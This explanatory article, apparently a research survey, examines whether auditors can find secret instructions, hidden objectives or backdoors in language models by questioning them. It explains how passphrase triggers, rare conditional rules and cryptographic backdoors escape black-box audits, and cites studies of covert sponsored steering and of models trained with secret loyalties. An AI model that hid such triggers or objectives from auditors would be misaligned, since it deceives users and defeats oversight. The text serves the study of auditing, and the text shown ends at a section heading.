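# Can an AI system follow secret instructions without its behaviour revealing them?

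## Secret instructions, hidden objectives and what an observer can see

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one word piece (a token) at a time, and those answers depend on more than the user's question. The company or person who deploys the model, its operator, usually places a system prompt before the conversation, a text that the model reads and the user normally does not see. The operator can also train the model further on chosen examples. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and produces a fine-tuned policy, a way of behaving that is stored in those numbers and not as text anyone could read out. Either method can give the system a secret instruction, meaning any rule that shapes its behaviour and that someone withholds from the people using or examining the system.

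Operators often have ordinary reasons to keep their prompts secret, such as preventing competitors from copying them. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked. In a smaller set covering every vendor, 35 of the 62 used some defence against tampering with the prompt, and most of those only told the model not to disclose its instructions. Outsiders also plant secret instructions. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies to insert promotional instructions into the memory of people's AI assistants.

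An auditor examines a system for rules or objectives that its operator wants to keep secret. Often the auditor can only question the system and read its answers. Whether that is enough to find a secret rule depends heavily on what kind of rule it is.

### A shopping assistant with a secret

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that helps customers choose a kettle, and has secretly told it to favour one brand. This instruction could take at least three forms.

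- **Constant version.** The assistant tilts every answer slightly. Left alone it would recommend the brand to 20% of customers, and with the instruction it recommends it to 25%.
- **Conditional version.** The assistant pushes the brand only when several conditions hold together: the customer wants a gift, sets no price limit and mentions no rival brand.
- **Passphrase version.** The assistant behaves honestly unless the first message is one exact string of characters, which a partner website could send on its visitors' behalf. Then it recommends nothing but the brand.

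Let x be the conversation so far, s the secret, and f_s(x) the probability distribution over the system's answers. It is a distribution because language models usually pick each token partly at random. Let f_0 be the same assistant without the secret. A query consists of one x chosen by the auditor and the system's answer to it. The auditor wants to learn about s from queries, and usually has no copy of f_0 to compare with.

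*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment close to the constant version. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books and conceal that it was doing so, 40.7% of participants picked one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Only 14.6% of these participants reported any steering. The bias was clear in the totals, but only to someone who knew which books were sponsored.

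An observer is less likely to discover a conditional rule by accident. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, note that a hidden agenda may appear only for certain phrasings or certain kinds of user. A rule that an operator wrote to apply always can also turn out to be conditional in practice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding thirty tokens to the user's request removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested.

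### Wording, rule and objective

The shop has three things to hide. The first is the wording of the instruction in the system prompt. The second is the rule, which is the pattern of answers that the instruction produces and which f_s describes. The third is the objective that the rule serves, such as earning a commission on the brand or clearing old stock. A hidden objective is a goal that the system pursues without disclosing it. An observer can discover any one of these three without discovering the others.

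Many differently worded prompts produce much the same behaviour. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, built a test that compares the answers of two deployments to detect whether one is running a copy of the other's prompt. They then had a language model rewrite the prompts, in the most severe case completely. The test still separated the rewritten copies from unrelated prompts, with a score of at least 0.889 on each of six sets of tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About 25 queries were enough. An operator who keeps a prompt's exact wording secret therefore still reveals the behaviour it produces, which may be what a competitor wants.

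How much a model's answers reveal about its prompt depends heavily on the question. On average, the prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in the answers that Chen and colleagues collected. The figure was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where a prompt can change how the model lays out its reasoning, and 1.7% for exam questions with one standard answer. Asking the shopping assistant for the boiling point of water will therefore reveal very little about which kettles it favours.

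The same many-to-one problem arises when inferring a prompt from a model's answers, because different prompts can produce similar answers. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) searched for prompts that make a model's answers as likely as the original prompt does. It found nearly gibberish prompts that matched the original's behaviour more closely than most of the fluent guesses GPT-4 made from the same answers. *PTP* (2026) describes a model trained to infer the prompt from a response. The model can offer several plausible prompts for a single response, sometimes including the true one, but nothing in the response shows which one is true.

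The objective is even harder to observe. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures how far chatbots favour their own makers when users ask about unfavourable news. On its scale, 1 would mean that a model always answers favourably about its own company and unfavourably about others, and the models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, score 0.15. The score describes a pattern in the models' answers, which fits a deliberate instruction and training text that happened to flatter the company equally well. Even a leaked instruction to put one kettle brand first would not show why it was given.

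### What the observer can see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and see answers. The text of an answer does not fully record what the model computed. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) notes that different inputs can produce the same text, and that the same input can produce different texts on different runs. The auditor also cannot study the product's parts separately. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. If the shopping assistant never names a certain rival, the cause could be its prompt, its weights or a filter that deletes the name afterwards.

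Some interfaces also return logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token. Logits help most with the constant version. An auditor who sees only text has to ask the same question hundreds of times to tell a 25% chance of recommending the brand from a 20% chance. With logits, the auditor can learn from a single query how probable the brand's name is at a given point in the answer.

White-box access, the ability to inspect a model's code, weights and internal activity as it runs, can settle questions of wording that the model's text leaves open. In one test in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), a reconstruction method used only the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an old model, to recover all 100 prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that under certain conditions each pattern of internal activity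 comes from exactly one input, so the remaining difficulty is computing that input efficiently. This helps with a system prompt but not with a fine-tuned policy, which has no wording to recover.

The natural place to look for a fine-tuned policy is the training data. Casper and colleagues include this data in "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. A few thousand training conversations in which gift-buyers always end up with the same kettle would reveal the policy, even if no auditor ever thought of the right question to ask the model.

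The names for the levels in between vary between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as logits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to system prompts and logs without any view of the internals. Only the second kind of access would let an auditor read the shop's instruction directly.

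Outside auditors mostly work near the bottom of this scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. The time allowed can also be short. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

### Feasible work, keys and triggers

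In principle, an auditor can always find the passphrase by trying every possible string. If the passphrase is 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 candidates, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take more than 600 billion years. The shop can multiply that time by 26 by adding one letter, which takes almost no effort.

Theorists call a method feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every string of n letters takes 26ⁿ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power, so it counts as infeasible. The convention is crude, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, while trying every string can find a short passphrase quickly. But it lets theorists prove results about all feasible methods at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

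Most such proofs assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. Any computer can do it instantly, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

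Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key. Without the key, no feasible test can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones. The shop could apply such a function to each customer's account number to decide who sees the favoured brand first. Someone with the key could predict every choice, but the choices would look like coin flips to everyone else.

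A trigger is the input or condition that activates a hidden rule, such as the passphrase, or a gift-buyer with no price limit. A backdoor is a planted change that alters behaviour only when its trigger is present. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm keeps a key that shows how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the program always approves the loan, and sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect some backdoors of this kind.

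The simplest trigger is a single input, as in a point function, which gives a special answer on exactly one input, like a password check. Triggers can also be much looser and need no fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. In ordinary chat, the models' output stayed very close to that of the original models.

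Even if an auditor has the code, an operator could obfuscate it, which means rewriting the program so that it computes the same thing but the code doesn't reveal how. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) that no method does this perfectly for every program, though weaker forms of obfuscation remain possible.

### How much a secret can do before it shows

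Questioning an AI system cannot reveal a secret instruction that never changes its answers. For example, if a shop stocks only one brand, telling its AI assistant to favour that brand has no effect, so f_s(x) = f_0(x) for every question x, where f_s(x) and f_0(x) are the answers with and without the instruction. The more interesting question is how much a secret instruction can change the answers before an observer can detect it.

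One way to measure the effect is to average the gap between f_s(x) and f_0(x) over the messages that customers really send. Take 100,000 conversations:

| Version | What changes | Extra recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% becomes 25% in every conversation | 5,000 |
| Conditional | 20% becomes 100% in one conversation in 200 | 400 |
| Passphrase | nothing, unless someone sends the string | 0 among ordinary customers |

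An auditor who sends typical customer messages samples from the same average, so in the constant and conditional versions the shop cannot influence its ordinary customers without leaving a trace in the answers to ordinary questions. It can make the trace fainter only by reducing its influence or concentrating it on fewer people. The passphrase version avoids this trade-off because it affects only messages that somebody deliberately sends with the passphrase. The partner website can make the assistant push the brand on thousands of its visitors while an auditor's typical questions reveal nothing.

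A trace in the assistant's behaviour also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will discover the secret instruction. The auditor has to think of counting kettle brands, and needs some idea of what an honest assistant would recommend, because a rate of 25% might just mean that the kettle is good.

### What proofs, experiments and leaks can establish

A proof like that of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every feasible test, which no experiment can do. But it holds only if its underlying assumption is true, and it concerns systems that someone has built in a particular way. It does not show whether any product on the market contains such a backdoor.

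In an experiment, the researchers plant the secret themselves, so they can count how often an auditor finds it. The results cover only the models and methods they tested. Lamerton and Roger used three sizes of one model family, Qwen-2.5. A technique that fails on those models might work better on another, and auditors might later invent a better technique.

Of these sources, only leaks concern real operators' instructions, but they are also the least controlled. Of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, 31 came from a vendor's own publications. The other 376 were leaked or reconstructed, and the researchers could not verify that they were accurate or complete. Even a genuine leaked prompt gives only the wording, so someone still has to question the product to learn what rule it follows.

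## Secrets that questioning can recover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how many questions someone needs to ask to reproduce an unknown rule. They call a class of rules learnable from queries if a feasible number of questions is enough to reproduce any rule in it. Many instructions that a shop might give its AI assistant belong to such a class. But guarantees of learnability often allow errors on rare inputs, and a careful operator would make a secret instruction apply only to those inputs.

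### Membership and equivalence queries

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out the standard framework, in which a learner must identify an unknown set exactly. For the kettle shop, this is the set of conversations in which the secret rule fires, meaning that it changes the assistant's behaviour. In a membership query, the learner picks one conversation and is told whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is a conversation that the proposed rule and the real one treat differently.

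An auditor can make membership queries by talking to the assistant, as long as the answers show whether the rule fired. Equivalence queries are harder to make, because the shop is unlikely to tell the auditor whether a guess is right. Angluin suggests testing each guess on random inputs instead. If a guess is wrong about at least 1% of conversations, 300 random ones will expose the error about 95% of the time. A guess that passes this test can still be wrong about rare conversations, so the auditor ends up with an approximate rule.

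Angluin gave an efficient method that uses both kinds of query to learn rules that list several alternatives, each requiring certain features to be present. Suppose the assistant pushes the brand to customers who mention either a wedding and a gift or a new kitchen and good design. The auditor first guesses that the rule never fires and gets back a counterexample, perhaps a long message about a wedding gift for a couple in Leeds who drink green tea. The auditor then removes the features one at a time, restoring any whose removal stops the rule from firing, until only "wedding" and "gift" remain. The auditor adds this pair to the guess and asks for another counterexample. Learning a rule with m alternatives over n features takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and m × n membership queries.

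Most of the power comes from the counterexamples. Angluin constructed a family of rules over n pairs of features. Each rule fires when both features of any pair are present, or when one extra combination is present, made up of one feature from each pair. Without counterexamples, a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find the extra combination. With 20 pairs that is over a million queries, so an auditor could quickly learn 20 of the shop's 21 alternatives and never find the last.

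Equivalence queries alone are not enough either. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no polynomial-time method using only those queries can identify every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and can be in only a limited number of states. It could describe an assistant that starts pushing the brand after the customer has turned down two suggestions. Membership and equivalence queries together identify these machines efficiently. Without counterexamples, though, even a short, simple rule can be very hard to find. A machine that accepts only one passphrase of n binary digits needs just n + 2 states, but finding that passphrase can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

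### Finding the conditions of a rule

In the conditional version of the shop's secret, suppose conversations differ in n yes/no features, such as whether the customer wants a gift or sets a price limit. The rule applies only when k particular features have the right values. The difficulty is that the auditor knows the n features, but not which k matter or what values they need.

The auditor can write test conversations by tossing a fair coin for each feature. Each of the k conditions then has a 1/2 chance of being met, so the rule fires with probability 2⁻ᵏ and the auditor needs 2ᵏ tries on average to see it fire once. The auditor then takes the conversation that triggered the rule and changes one feature at a time. If the rule stops firing, that feature is one of the conditions, and its original value is the required one. This takes n more queries.

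| Features (n) | Conditions (k) | Average tries until the rule first fires | Queries to identify the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| 40 | 5 | 32 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | about 10¹² | 40 |

The hard part is triggering the secret behaviour for the first time. If it depends on five conditions, 95 tries will trigger it at least once about 95% of the time. With 40 conditions, an auditor who sends a thousand questions a second would need about 35 years on average. Cleverer questions can't help much, because each failed conversation rules out only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible rules. Angluin proved that any method may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries when all n features matter.

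If even one customer saves a suspicious conversation, the auditor may be able to skip this search, so an auditor looking for conditional rules should probably collect complaints before writing test questions.

An auditor who chooses the questions can usually reach the first success sooner. In the earlier example, the shop's three conditions were all met in only one real conversation in 200, perhaps because few customers want a gift and set no price limit. If the auditor writes the conversations and tosses a coin to decide whether to meet each condition, all three are met in one conversation in eight on average.

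The search is trivial if every condition requires a feature to be present, because a single conversation containing all 40 features would trigger the rule, whatever k is. The shop's rule avoids this weakness because it requires two features, a price limit and a rival brand, to be absent.

The auditor needs more questions when answers are random. An honest assistant would recommend the brand 20% of the time anyway, so one recommendation does not show that the rule was triggered. The auditor can repeat each question up to five times, stopping at the first answer that omits the brand. An honest assistant would name the brand five times in a row only once in 3,125 attempts on average. With n = 40 and k = 5, the repetition raises the average total from 72 questions to about 225.

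A more serious problem is that the auditor in this calculation is given the list of features. A real conversation has no such list, and a rule might depend on something the auditor never thought to vary, like the day of the week. At least the number of queries grows slowly with the length of the list. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, study rules that are decision trees, meaning branching series of yes/no checks. They cite a method by Feldman whose number of queries grows roughly as 2²ᵈ × log n, where n is the number of features and d is the largest number of checks on any path. Each extra check multiplies the number of queries by four, while going from 40 features to 40,000 does not quite triple it. An auditor can therefore include many features that seem irrelevant.

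### Rules built from a few patterns

Kushilevitz and Mansour (1993), in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, found a much more general method. It treats a rule as a function f of n yes/no features, with values between −1 and 1, and breaks it into simple patterns. Each pattern belongs to a set S of features. The pattern χ_S(x) equals 1 when an even number of the features in S hold in the input x, and −1 when an odd number do. Any function of this kind is a weighted sum of patterns:

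f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

The weight f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. There are 2ⁿ patterns, so listing all the weights is infeasible, but for some functions only a few are nonzero. A function is d-sparse if at most d of its weights are nonzero.

The theorem covers any f whose average squared difference from some d-sparse function is at most ε over uniformly random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner who can choose the inputs can find a function g whose average squared difference from f is at most a constant times ε. The time and the number of queries are polynomial in n, d, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

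The method finds the large weights by repeatedly splitting the patterns into groups. It first separates the patterns that include the first feature from those that do not, then splits both groups by the second feature, and so on. At each stage it estimates the sum of the squared weights in each group and discards the groups with small sums. The squared weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 groups at any stage can have a sum of 0.01 or above. Once the method has split on every feature, each remaining group contains a single pattern.

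A rule with k conditions is a sum of 2ᵏ patterns, each with a weight of size 2⁻ᵏ. The method can find all 32 patterns when k = 5, but there are about 10¹² when k = 40. The theorem still holds for k = 40 but is useless to the auditor, because the method can satisfy the guarantee by returning the function "never fires", which is wrong on only about one input in 10¹².

### Why choosing questions beats watching

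To estimate a group's squared weights, the learner has to compare pairs of inputs that differ in some of the earlier features and agree on all the later ones. A learner who chooses the inputs can easily make such pairs, but one who watches random conversations will almost never see one, since two random inputs agree on 39 particular features about once in 550 billion pairs. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, point out that the method is unusable in the many applications where the learner can't choose inputs.

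Another method might still have learned the same rules from random examples. The noisy parity problem is the standard evidence against this. In this problem, the secret is a set S of features, and the rule fires when an odd number of them hold, except that each answer is wrong with some fixed probability below 1/2. If S contains at least two features and customers' features are random, no single feature helps predict the rule's behaviour, so the shop's gift-buyers would see the favoured brand exactly as often as everyone else.

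Without the errors, an observer could work out S from a little more than n random examples by solving a system of linear equations. Solving the system means adding many examples together, which also combines their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman calculate in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each answer is wrong a quarter of the time, the sum of s answers is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)ˢ⁺¹. For 20 answers, that is about one in two million better than chance.

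A number of examples proportional to n still contains enough information to identify S, but the obvious way to compute S is to compare all 2ⁿ candidate sets with the data. Blum and colleagues found a faster method, but its running time and the number of examples it needs still grow as 2 to the power of a multiple of n/log n, which is only slightly slower than exponential growth.

The problem is easy for an auditor who can choose the questions. The auditor sends two conversations that differ in a single feature. If the system made no errors, its answer would change exactly when that feature belongs to S. If it errs a quarter of the time, each pair gives the right conclusion with probability 5/8, so the auditor repeats the comparison with different pairs and takes a majority vote. About 270 pairs per feature, or some 21,600 questions in total, are enough to classify all 40 features correctly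 with 99% probability. Doubling the number of features to 80 slightly more than doubles the number of questions, but it squares the number of candidate sets that a passive observer would have to compare.

The difficulty of noisy parity is a widely used but unproven assumption. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses it to show that another problem is hard for learners who see only samples. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026) strengthened the case for this assumption in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*. They proved that a method for solving a small fraction of noisy parity problems would yield one that solves almost all problems of a related, smaller size, so hard cases can't be rare.

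A regulator who receives only logs of real conversations is a passive observer. The regulator can work out many simpler rules from the logs and see what customers experienced. But some rules are infeasible to work out even from a complete set of logs, although a few thousand well-chosen questions would reveal them.

### Measuring a slight, constant bias

An auditor doesn't need to find a trigger for a constant bias, because every relevant question provides some evidence of it. The auditor does have to distinguish the bias from chance.

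Suppose one assistant recommends the brand with probability p and a comparison assistant does so with probability q. The usual approximation for the number of answers the auditor needs from each is

N ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. To distinguish a 60% recommendation rate from 50%, the auditor needs about 390 answers from each assistant. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 39,000 from each, or a hundred times as many for a difference one-tenth the size. This is in line with the general rule, which Blum and colleagues also use, that measuring a frequency to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² samples. Detecting the shop's shift from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 answers from each assistant.

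These figures all depend on a comparison model without the instruction. A 60% rate from the shop's assistant alone is not evidence of a bias, even if it is measured very precisely. Salvi and colleagues had a baseline for their e-book experiment because they chose the sponsored books at random, but an outside auditor of a real shop has no such baseline.

If the secret is in the system prompt, the auditor may be able to rent the same model, run it without the shop's prompt and compare the recommendations. This works only if the auditor knows which model and version the shop uses. Legitimate instructions in the prompt, such as a list of kettles in stock, will also change the recommendations. If the secret policy was fine-tuned into the model, the auditor needs a copy from before that training, and the operator may have the only one. The auditor can also swap the brand names on two otherwise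 identical kettles. This reveals whether the model favours a name, but not whether anyone instructed it to.

An auditor who doesn't know which brand to suspect needs surprisingly few extra answers. Testing one brand for a ten-point bias takes about 390 answers from each assistant. Testing 20 brands takes about 730, and testing a thousand takes about 1,200, because testing more brands requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The auditor can use the same answers to test every brand, as long as the questions give each one a chance to appear. Reusing answers doesn't save work in this way when the secret is a rule with many conditions, because most answers contain no evidence of the rule.

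### Low logit rank in language models

The theorems so far concern rules over a fixed list of yes/no features, while language models produce probability distributions over long texts. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a regularity in those distributions that might make them learnable.

They arrange a model's behaviour in a large table, the logit matrix. Each row is a history h, the text so far. Each column combines a possible continuation f with a token z that might come after it. The entry is the logit of z once the model has read h followed by f:

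L(z | h, f) = log P(z | h, f) − the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

For the shopping assistant, a row could be a customer's opening message, and a column could be the words "I would recommend the" followed by a brand name.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. If the rank is 1, every row is a multiple of a single row. A model has logit rank d if none of its logit matrices, however large, has a rank above d. Its behaviour after any conversation is then a weighted combination of its behaviour after d basic conversations. Golowich and colleagues proved that such a model is equivalent to a simple network whose memory is a list of d numbers. Each new token updates the list by a linear rule.

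Real models are not exactly low rank, so the researchers measured how close they come. They tested five open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, using text from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and the web. The matrices had up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, usually with the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation.

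They then computed the matrices' singular values, which measure how much each successive dimension contributes. The i-th value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α usually slightly above 1/2. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough to approximate the matrix to a given relative accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. Below 1/2, the rank needed grows in proportion to the matrix's size. α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b but about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training, so the structure comes from training and not from the network's design.

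In one experiment, researchers approximated a model's response to a target prompt by combining its outputs on unrelated prompts, including scrambled text. Over 15 tokens, this approximation was closer to the model's real behaviour than an earlier training checkpoint was. The researchers had to query the target prompt to find the right combination, though they suggest that querying a different model might be enough. A model's behaviour in one context therefore contains a good deal of information about its behaviour in others. This should concern an operator who protects a secret by blocking questions about it.

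### A theorem for approximately low-rank models

Random samples are not enough to learn these models in general. Even a model of logit rank 2 can express noisy parity, so an efficient method that learned every low-rank model from samples would also solve noisy parity. The October paper therefore let the learner make logit queries, submitting any text and receiving the logits for the next token. It proved that polynomially many queries are enough when the rank is exactly d.

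In December, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extended the result to models that only approximately have low rank. Their method builds a copy of the model in much the same way that Angluin's learner builds a rule:

1. It selects a set of basic histories and a set of test continuations, and uses them to predict the model's logits.
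2. It draws fresh text from the real model and compares the predictions with the real logits.
3. If they disagree, it adds the continuation that exposed the error to the test set and starts again.

Each disagreement is a counterexample that reveals a direction the test set had missed. In a space of d dimensions, this can happen at most d times at each position in the text, up to logarithmic factors, so the process ends. The learner then has a copy that is close to the original in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event. The theorem also implies a weaker version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's result.

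The number of queries is polynomial, but it grows as the thirteenth power of the text's length. For a text of 100 tokens, that factor alone is 10²⁶. A simplified version of the method did work on TinyStories-8M, a toy model that writes children's stories. The copy wrote fairly readable text, with errors such as a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

A larger gap lies between the theorem's assumption and the measurements. In OLMo2-1b, the average error of the best rank-d approximation fell roughly as d^(−0.1), while the proof requires an error below d^(−9.5). Ignoring constants, the observed error at rank 100 would be about 0.6, and the proof requires it to be below 10⁻¹⁹. At the observed rate, halving the error means multiplying the rank by about a thousand. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better proof could remove the dependence on d. Until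 someone closes the gap, the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn a model like OLMo2-1b, let alone a much larger commercial one.

Many products also return only text. An observer can estimate logits by sampling the same next token repeatedly, but an unlikely token may need an enormous number of samples. Some interfaces let the observer raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and reduces the number of samples needed to a polynomial one. The December paper leaves open whether ordinary sampling of chosen prompts is enough. The theorem therefore does not cover a product whose operator hides the logits and fixes the temperature, but this does not prove that the secret is safe.

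### Why a close copy can miss a trigger

Even with a much better theorem of this kind, the copy could miss a rare trigger, because the theorem measures closeness on average. It assumes that the real model is near a low-rank one only on typical text, and its guarantee can hold even if the copy is completely wrong about an event that is rare enough.

Suppose a trigger appears in one text in 200 and raises the chance of a recommendation from 20% to 100%. A copy without the rule can differ from the original by as little as 0.004 in total variation distance, so the learner needs an error below 0.004 to be sure of capturing the rule. The bound on the number of queries grows as the fourth power of 1/error, which makes it about four billion times larger at that error than at an error near 1. If the trigger is a passphrase of 20 random letters, the learner cannot feasibly reach a small enough error.

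The relevant average is over text that the model itself would write, which may differ from what customers send. A phrase that a partner website adds to thousands of messages could be extremely rare in the model's own output. The method is also unlikely to try such a phrase by chance, because each query joins two pieces of text sampled from the model, with one freely chosen token between them.

A low-rank model can still respond to a secret passphrase. Suppose the assistant behaves one way for ordinary customers and another way for people who open with the passphrase, and each behaviour has rank d. The combined model's rank is at most 2d plus the number of tokens in the passphrase, so it can satisfy the theorem's assumption exactly. The learner could then obtain a copy that recommends kettles as the shop's assistant does to nearly everyone, but has no trace of the passphrase.

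## Secrets that no feasible amount of questioning finds

How rare a trigger must be to escape an audit is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each test conversation has a probability ε of setting off the secret rule, independently of the others. The chance that m conversations all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). To find the trigger with probability 1 − η, the auditor therefore needs about

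m = ln(1/η) / ε

random queries, as Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out. For 95% confidence, ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3.

| Chance per conversation (ε) | Random queries for 95% confidence | Conversations affected per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 |

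The last row matters when a failure could be catastrophic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. According to the paper, developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, and no known method achieves this through black-box testing alone.

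If each conversation counts as one opportunity to fail, that means 3 billion clean tests. An auditor who sends a thousand a second would finish in 35 days, so the testing is expensive but not infeasible in the theorists' sense. The figure also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the auditor recognises any failure, and these conditions are harder to meet. If the auditor recognises only one triggered answer in ten, all the query counts rise tenfold. Fewer tests are independent than appear to be. DeepMind used eleven tests of whether the model understood its own situation, and Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them essentially tested whether it noticed that a task required editing a configuration file.

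### When tests differ from real use

Srivastava drops the assumption that tests resemble real use. The rule acts with probability at most ε in tests and at least δ in use. L is the extra harm it does when it acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor wants to estimate the average harm in use.

A passive auditor draws m random test inputs and sees only the answers. Srivastava compares an honest system with one that has the secret rule, and proves that for at least one of them the auditor's average error is at least

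(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The two systems answer identically unless a test contains the trigger, and the probability that all m tests miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. If they do, the auditor sees the same evidence from both systems, even though their true harm differs by δL. Suppose a partner website sends the kettle shop 30% of its visitors and puts the trigger in all their messages, while only one test in a million contains it. If L is 1, the auditor's error after 100,000 tests is still at least 0.068, or nearly seven percentage points.

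The proof assumes that the two systems behave exactly alike when the trigger is absent, which makes the rule easier to hide. It also assumes that a triggered answer always reveals the rule, which helps the auditor.

Test conditions can differ from conditions in use by accident. Srivastava gives the examples of a chatbot tested on text with little abusive language and then used by abusive people, and a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then bought by someone who lives where it snows. An auditor can close these gaps by testing the chatbot on abusive text and the car in snow, since nothing prevents anyone from producing those conditions.

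An adaptive auditor, who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, is therefore a more serious opponent. To defeat this auditor, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, using a random polynomial with as many coefficients as the auditor has queries. Earlier answers then give no hint about where the next trigger lies. Each new question hits one with probability ε, however cleverly the auditor chose it, and m questions together succeed with probability at most mε. The auditor's average error in the worst case is at least

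(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

This resembles the passive result, with ε in place of δ. With the same figures as before, the guaranteed error falls from 0.068 to about 0.0000002. It falls because, as Srivastava acknowledges, a randomly placed trigger is on average as rare in use as in testing. A rule that acts in one test in a million is hard to find, but it also affects only about one customer in a million.

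A rule that stays dormant in tests and acts often in use needs an insider who knows something the auditor does not. For example, the shop could recognise the auditor's account and switch the rule off, although an auditor who borrowed ordinary customers' accounts would get around this. A random passphrase that activates the rule is a stronger method. If the auditor can only question the system, this method needs no cryptographic assumption, because each failed guess rules out only one string. But one leaked conversation reveals the passphrase, and then anybody can use it anywhere.

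Srivastava's cryptographic version gives every triggered message its own password. It uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the rule acts when f(π) = x. If each part is n binary digits long, a random input triggers the rule with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The partner website holds the trapdoor, so it can compute a matching π for any x and trigger the rule in every message it sends.

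Srivastava also points out that the result holds only if the auditor cannot compute f. Otherwise the auditor could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and send the pair. Keeping the secret therefore requires hiding the check as well as the trapdoor.

### A backdoor that checks for a signature

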